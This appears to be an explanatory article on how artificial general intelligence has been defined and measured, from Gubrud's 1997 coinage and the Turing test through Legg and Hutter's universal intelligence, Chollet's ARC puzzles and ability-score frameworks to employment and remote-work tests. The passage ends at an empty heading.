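# Artificial general intelligence as a target: definitions, the claim that it could do any paid clerical task, and the distance from real systems

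## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where does the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Most computer programs do one kind of thing, such as playing chess or reading number plates. An AGI would handle conversation, bookkeeping, travel plans, contract law and much else, and would learn new kinds of work without a programmer rebuilding it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others have announced that they intend to build one.

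Researchers have never agreed on what counts as AGI. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition: AI that automates nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including projects that take months. A machine as good as an ordinary adult at most mental tasks would arguably meet the common definition but fall well short of METR's, since ordinary adults are not experts at most jobs. Many disputes about AGI stem from definitions that differ on which tasks count, how well the machine must do them and how much it may cost to run.

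### Narrow and general competence

Researchers contrast AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system that does one kind of task and must be reprogrammed or retrained by people before it can do another. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not work on any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson, a question-answering system, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. To use Watson's technology for insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to rewrite much of the program, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand.

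The analogy depends on who does the adapting. People who change jobs adapt themselves, sometimes a good deal, with some teaching. Adams and colleagues' first requirement for AGI is likewise that new tasks must not require reprogramming. They took their list of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray, whose version called for a fixed structure across all tasks. Adams and colleagues loosened this so that a system could change its own structure drastically and still qualify, as long as a programmer didn't make the changes.

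Combining many narrow programs does not obviously produce a general one. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow algorithms of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, as MIRI conceded nearly every human is. It still could not transfer what it learned in one domain to another, or tackle problems its builders had not foreseen. This is a problem for any attempt to detect AGI with a fixed list of tasks, because a large enough bundle of programs could complete the list and then fail at the first task outside it.

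### Where the term comes from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. Adams and colleagues trace the goal to the founders of AI research in the 1950s, whose successors, after many attempts at broad intelligence, largely settled for programs that did one thing well. The earliest documented use of the term is in a 1997 paper about war. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates the term to the mid-twentieth century, but that date seems to fit the goal rather than the term.

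Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried about an arms race between countries with self-copying factories and thinking machines. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included organizing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. The machines did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

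That definition suited Gubrud's argument. He thought that human beings had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War, because even highly motivated people get tired, make mistakes and resist being marched into senseless wars. A machine that could replace them at every stage would remove that limit. He also expected a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence to outperform people in practice, since it would need no rest and manufacturers could copy it instead of educating each new one for twenty years. The earliest definition of AGI therefore already depended on whether a machine could take over human work.

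The researchers who made the term common arrived at it separately. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. In the published book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had not had a name before. They distinguished it from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

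Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a 2026 article in *Scientific American*, describes AGI as the term that united a dissenting community that had held on through the 1990s, a lean period for the field. Goertzel told him that if you talked then about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The group used "general" partly as a protest against colleagues who had given up on the original goal, and they emphasized flexibility and learning more than replacing workers.

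Psychologists had already argued over whether intelligence is a single general ability. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one factor, *g*, represents a person's overall intellectual ability. Later psychologists doubted this, because the same person can be strong in one area and weak in another. With that history in view, Adams and colleagues judged a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI to be practically impossible. They settled for a rougher goal borrowed from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, a system that can learn the jobs people do for pay. Goertzel co-wrote the paper, so by 2012 the dissenters' research program and Gubrud's standard of useful work had converged, apparently without anyone planning it.

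### The Turing test

Long before anyone spoke of AGI, the best-known standard for a thinking machine was the Turing test, which is based on a parlour game. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. The test is appealing because a typed conversation can cover almost any subject. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

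Researchers who wanted to build general machines came to see imitation as a poor target. The Turing test rewards a program for being mistaken for a person, which favors some traits that have little to do with competence. In 1991, a program won the first Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, partly by imitating human typing errors. A machine that could instantly multiply twenty-digit numbers would have to hide that ability. Critics have called the test too easy, because human judges are fallible, and too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. Nilsson wanted to replace it with an "employment test" based on the jobs that machines can do. In 2013, MIRI listed four possible tests for AGI in apparent order of difficulty, with a version of the Turing test at the easy end.

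Language models have since passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), students and paid online participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The same model managed 36% when given only some background facts and the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added fifteen-minute tests of the newer GPT-5 and reported three systems at or above 50%.

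As a baseline, Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took it for the human in 23% of games and were therefore right 77% of the time, which puts ELIZA only seven points short of Turing's forecast. They mostly explained their choices by style and the flow of the conversation, and seldom by knowledge or reasoning. Benjamin Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

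A newer experiment, reported in Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs markedly from its written one. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2 were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to rule out that judges have a modest real advantage. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. The model had written its own role instructions from the same description of the game that the human players received. Bergen had suspected that models could act human but could not work out for themselves how to do it, and this result is evidence against that, at least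 for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, rather than as a test of intelligence.

### Breadth and level

The range of tasks a machine can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request that a user could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this breadth comes from the way developers train the models. They train them only to predict the next word of a text, but doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, which lets users ask for an open-ended range of things. Evidence from human beings doesn't support the idea that language brings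 general ability with it, since brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. The argument that it does so in machines has to rest on how language models in particular work.

Recent usage conflates the two measures, breadth and level of ability. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. Goertzel, who always expected machines to surpass people, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". That level is also hard to define. MIRI doubted that any single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs, so a machine that equalled a competent professional in every occupation would have a wider range than any human. Someone who counts only breadth could reasonably have called a clumsy chatbot of the early 2020s an AGI, but no person could meet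 a standard that requires expert performance in every field.

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence have come to cover fewer tasks. Science News describes an early ideal of a computer that could do anything a person could, including fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of those that are economically valuable.

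### Ability, use and cost

What a machine can do, whether anyone uses it for that, and what it costs to run are separate facts, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another. Nilsson ran into this problem with his own proposal, which first required programs to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. He then amended it to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer had done so. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

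How much a machine is used depends on more than what it can do. METR lists adoption rates and regulatory barriers among the factors that will determine how AGI affects employment and wages. Steady clerical employment is therefore weak evidence that machines cannot do clerical work. Some definitions of AGI ignore this distinction between capability and use. METR cites two that are based on economic results, one on $100 billion in profits and the other on world economic growth of 10% a year. A machine that could do every office job would not meet either definition as long as the law kept it out of offices, while a sufficiently profitable narrow product might meet the first.

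A system can be able to do a task but cost too much to be useful for it. In early 2025 Science News reported on o3, an OpenAI model that had made a large advance on a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to test flexible reasoning. Running o3 cost about $30 a puzzle in an efficient mode and as much as about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Results at that price are good evidence of what a machine can do, but few employers would pay it for routine work. If the price fell to a few cents, many more people would have reason to use the model, even though it would be no more capable.

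## How do definitions based on ability and learning work?

Some researchers define general intelligence by what a machine can do or learn, regardless of which jobs it could hold. They disagree about whether the definition should account for the data, time and computing power the machine uses, and whether humans are the right standard of comparison.

### Universal intelligence

The most abstract definition applies to any system, from a fly to a chatbot. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and drew from them the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning machines. They thought tests made for people were unsuitable for machines. An IQ score compares a person with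 a group of peers, and a comparison group of machines would change with every advance in technology. A bundle of narrow programs might also do well on IQ tests.

Legg and Hutter borrowed their framework from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent acts in an environment, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but it may be none or two if they are heavily biased, and an intelligent player would notice the bias after some rounds and switch. They relied on rewards, as animal trainers do, because they could not assume that every agent would understand instructions.

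Their formula adds up the agent's performance over every environment in a very large set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable ones, meaning those for which a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. The total reward in an environment can never exceed 1.
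- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because nobody can spread equal weight over an infinite set. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that prefer simple explanations do well under this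 weighting.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores low because it would get a high reward in the chess environment, which has a small weight, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

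Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. A search can find shorter programs for something, but cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest, because that would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore described the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and looked for a practical approximation. Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against the definition. They argued that randomness is also impossible to test for completely, and that if mathematicians defined it as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

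A more damaging problem is that K depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write the programs. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter knew of the problem, but expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice can determine an agent's score, and concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

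The formula also gives almost no weight to most of what people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A description of an office, with its files, staff and customers, would presumably need far more, so competence there would hardly affect the score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would outscore some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, which is the formula's justification for these weights.

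### Intelligence under limited resources

AIXI would need unlimited computing power. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, had already proposed a definition in 1995 that excludes such a machine. For Wang, intelligence is the ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system in this sense has fixed computing capacity, and it must work in real time and accept unforeseen tasks. People always work under these limits. A doctor in an emergency has to act before all the test results arrive, and learns from how the patient responds. With complete knowledge and unlimited time, the doctor could calculate the best treatment and, on Wang's view, would not need intelligence.

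Legg and Hutter replied that mentioning limited resources in a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that it is superfluous if every real system has limited resources, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

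The rat example does not really answer Wang, who was describing the conditions under which intelligence operates, not claiming that a smaller brain makes an animal more intelligent. The point about powerful computers is stronger. A machine that could solve any problem by brute calculation would be useful and dangerous in the same ways as an intelligent one, whatever we called it. The main difficulty with Wang's definition, though, is that it sets no threshold. An insect adapts to its surroundings with little knowledge and a tiny brain, so the definition needs a scale to distinguish an insect from a person, or a narrow program from an AGI.

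### Learning efficiency and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns limited experience into new skills. He treats skill as a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, because developers can also produce skill by supplying more training data or writing the solution into the program. If one program needs ten hours of practice to play a new game well and another needs ten thousand years of simulated practice to play it equally well, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

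Chollet's definition has four elements. Scope is the range of tasks considered. Generalization difficulty is how much those tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. Priors are what the system knew before it began to learn, and experience is what it has seen or practised since. A system is more intelligent if it becomes skilled at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with few priors and little experience. Chollet expressed this mathematically using algorithmic information theory, the theory of shortest programs from which Legg and Hutter took K, so his measure is also hard to calculate exactly.

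François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids, as a practical test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow an unstated rule. For example, the outputs might match the inputs except that yellow fills every area enclosed by a green line. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the correct output for a new input, cell by cell.

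The design of the puzzles follows from the definition. Every solver sees the same few examples, which limits experience on the puzzle itself. The puzzles require no language or school learning, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so people and machines can start from similar priors. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private, so memorized answers help little.

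Accuracy on ARC still leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. A later version of the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), therefore measures efficiency directly. It places the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment and compares the number of actions it takes to succeed with a baseline from people who are also new to the environment. The designers use this one count to cover data, time, computing power and risk. This makes it easy to compare people with machines, but a system could use enormous computing power between actions and still get an excellent score.

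The main difficulty is that ARC covers a much smaller range of tasks than Chollet's definition. Developers can also train a system on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which gives it the experience he wanted to limit. A machine that became excellent at grid puzzles this way might be no better at learning tax law. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions the definition itself. It accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

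### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind took human performance as its reference point. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues there proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares it to the industry's standard levels of driving automation. Generality here counts only the tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. The rows of the grid are those levels:

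| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | About equal to an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

The two columns are "narrow", for clearly defined tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at the "virtuoso" level in the narrow column, while Morris and colleagues classed the leading chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI". *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) identifies "Competent AGI" as the level closest to what most people mean by AGI. The grid allows two people to agree on a system's level even if they disagree about which level deserves the name AGI.

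Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that two columns are too few, because generality is a matter of degree and we need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. Their scale has six levels. AlphaGo, which plays one game, is at level 1. Waymo's self-driving cars, which handle a group of related tasks, are at level 2, and ChatGPT-3.5, which works in several different domains, is at level 3. Level 4 is for systems that can work in most domains of human thought, and level 5 is for systems that can work in all of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had made a smaller change, adding a "broad" column between narrow and general.

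The objection is sound, since the original grid puts a Go program and a self-driving car in the same column. But a longer scale doesn't settle how to count domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave level 3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could do much more, including operate a computer. The main difficulty with the 2023 grid is similar, because "most tasks" has no definite meaning without a list of tasks.

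Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of these to fail at some tasks that most people can do. Legg is a co-author, although in 2007 he and Hutter criticized tests of human abilities as too centred on humans.

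In this procedure, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they plot where the system falls in the human range for each faculty, which produces a profile rather than a single score.

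The comparison group is less demanding than in 2023, when "competent" meant the median of skilled adults. Yet few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would. The real share is probably higher, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with three hypothetical systems and did not score a real one. They judged existing tests inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Tools also make testing harder. Looking up a historical date on the internet is evidence that a system can search but not that it can remember, yet a test without tools would not reflect how people actually use the system. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how weakness in each faculty affects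 real-world performance.

### Ten human abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published scores for real systems in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

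| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a list of numbers in mind and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
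| Long-term memory storage | Recall a novel's ending discussed the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from this table.

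Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure cognitive ability separately from economic value, since narrow products such as the iPhone can earn billions. They also wanted to expose "capability contortions", their term for cases where a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model that stores nothing new can seem to remember a project if its user supplies all the documents again each time. This works for short projects but becomes inefficient and unreliable for those that take weeks.

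Because psychologists drew up the list before anyone was arguing about AGI, developers cannot choose only the abilities that suit their systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, but notes that adapting the tests and choosing the weights came later and involved discretion. It also distinguishes covering many areas from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which the ten scores do not directly require. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising evaluators to reword questions that a model may have seen. With this approach, however, different graders may reach different totals.

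Psychologists' lists also include bodily abilities such as touch and coordination, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A machine that scored perfectly on thought but zero on sensing and movement would get 50%. Researchers who use the theory's list of abilities still have to decide how much each one matters.

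### Averages and gaps

Because the ten abilities have equal weights, a system with full marks on nine of them and none on memory has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero because the memory score is zero.

The arithmetic mean suits the idea that generality is the share of human abilities a machine has, and it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean suits the idea that generality requires every ability, because each depends on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but concede that it can mislead. They write that a system with a 90% total and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

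Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions can count as generally intelligent, and objects that equal weights let points for speed offset that failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the same objection mathematically. He raises each score to an adjustable power *p*, takes the ordinary average, then takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down still more. The nine-ability system scores 90% when *p* is 1, 81% when *p* is one half and 0% when *p* is 0.

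Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58%, the total he worked from, to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%. To avoid calculating with zeros, he replaces them with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. The 16% depends on the number he chose. If zeros were replaced with one millionth of full marks, the nine-ability system would have a geometric mean of 25%, but if they were replaced with one billionth, it would have 13%.

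The choice of average also affects how much a system appears to improve. Fourati considers a version of GPT-5 whose memory-storage score rises from 0 to 30% with everything else unchanged. On the published scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Developers who trusted the geometric mean would work on memory first.

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part often limits a complex system. He also observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This second argument is weak because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

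Strict averages also have problems. A deaf adult with full marks on everything else would score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, though nobody would deny that this person has general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. Fourati finds that taking a weighted geometric mean of each score's components lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19% and its auditory score from 60% to nearly zero. With enough subdivisions, almost any person would have a zero somewhere. A formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot reflect how much more some of them matter. Most mental work is possible without hearing, but an inability to retain anything new would spoil any project that lasts for weeks.

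## Could an AGI do any paid clerical task?

One common standard for AGI is that it could do any clerical task that an employer now pays someone to do. Clerical tasks here are office work with records, documents, messages, schedules and calls that a person can do at a desk. The standard derives from a broader claim about all jobs, which Nils Nilsson made in 2005. Researchers who instead score a machine on a list of mental abilities have to decide how much each ability matters. Definitions based on paid work leave that decision to employers, who already pay for some combinations of abilities and not others.

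### The employment test

In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued that if researchers achieved human-level AI, an older term for much the same goal as AGI, machines could take over most paid work. AI programs would pass his "employment test" by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Unlike the Turing test, this test allows partial credit, so machines that could do 300 jobs on a list of 1,500 would score 20%.

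The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, reprints Nilsson's 22 example jobs, which he took from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500. They include receptionist, library assistant, proofreader, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, security guard and marriage counselor. Only a few are clerical, and even those involve some physical work, since receptionists greet visitors and library assistants reshelve books. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

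Nilsson's later amendment counts jobs that machines could do even if no employer uses the machines, but it does not specify which year's jobs belong on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a threshold, common in forecasting, that sets the year by requiring machines to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

Nilsson argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than automating one job at a time. These systems would start with built-in abilities that were minimal but still extensive. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he quoted Turing's observation that one universal computer can do the work of many special machines, because people can program it for each job instead of building a new machine. An educable system would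 extend this idea, since people could teach it a job instead of programming it. An office that bought new accounting software could retrain the system along with the staff, without waiting for a developer to rewrite a bookkeeping program.

### From all jobs to work at a computer

Early expectations for AI included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. But robots stayed clumsy. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines and vice versa. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says this is why common definitions of AGI narrowed to work at a computer.

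The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard of performance than Nilsson's, which required only acceptable work. The best defence of such definitions is in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which argues that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on work measures what society cares about.

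OpenAI has not used the charter's wording consistently. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. The wording can have legal consequences. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that court filings between Elon Musk and OpenAI made rulings depend on the definition of AGI. It also notes that definitions based on profit face the problem of deciding whether the AI itself created any new economic value.

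### Tests based on remote work

Remote work is any work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it the standard for AGI in "From GPT-4 to AGI", an essay in *Situational Awareness*. He imagined a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a company as a new employee does. It would read the company's documents and message history, attend video calls, use the same software as its colleagues and work alone for weeks to finish a project. He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, to a clever recruit five minutes into the first day. He thought it lacked knowledge of the company and the ability to work on long problems or operate a computer.

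Aschenbrenner equated AGI with the automation of basically all cognitive jobs, meaning any job that people could do remotely. Later in the same essay, he said he meant a system that could fully automate his or his friends' jobs, such as AI research. These standards differ, because a machine might do AI research before it could handle a difficult insurance claim, or the other way round.

Storyboard18's *Google DeepMind co-founder outlines laptop rule* describes a test for jobs from Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI. He considers a job mainly cognitive, and so more open to advanced AI, if a person can do it entirely with a screen, keyboard, camera, speaker, microphone and mouse. He made an exception for work that depends on human connection, such as that of an influencer, who needs only a laptop but whose followers may want a real person.

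In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed judging a machine by whether it could make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The machine would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents. He meant this as a test for "artificial capable intelligence", his name for a stage before AGI.

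Profit is a poor measure of breadth, although running a business requires many skills. Newman (2025), in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, lists choosing a good idea, hiring, avoiding fraud and keeping track of everything that has happened so far. Still, most competent shopkeepers could not multiply their money by ten in a few months. A machine might do so with one lucky product, even if it could not run a payroll.

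AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposed the test that comes closest to ordinary office work, the Turing-AGI test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

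The candidate does not know the task in advance. Ng considers this essential because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test questions. But one trial covers only one kind of work. A machine that could learn 80% of remote jobs would have an 80% chance of passing a trial on a job the judge picked at random, but only about an 11% chance of passing ten such trials in a row (0.8¹⁰). A convincing test would therefore need many judges and many jobs.

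| Standard | Work covered | Training allowed | Performance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | All paid jobs, including physical ones | Teaching for each job | Acceptable |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Not specified | Better than humans |
| Suleyman's test | Running one online business | Not specified | $1 million from $100,000 |
| Drop-in remote worker | All jobs that people could do remotely | Induction like a new employee's | Good enough to automate the job |
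| Turing-AGI test | Any remote work the judge chooses | A training period and feedback | Equal to a skilled human |

### How much work is remote?

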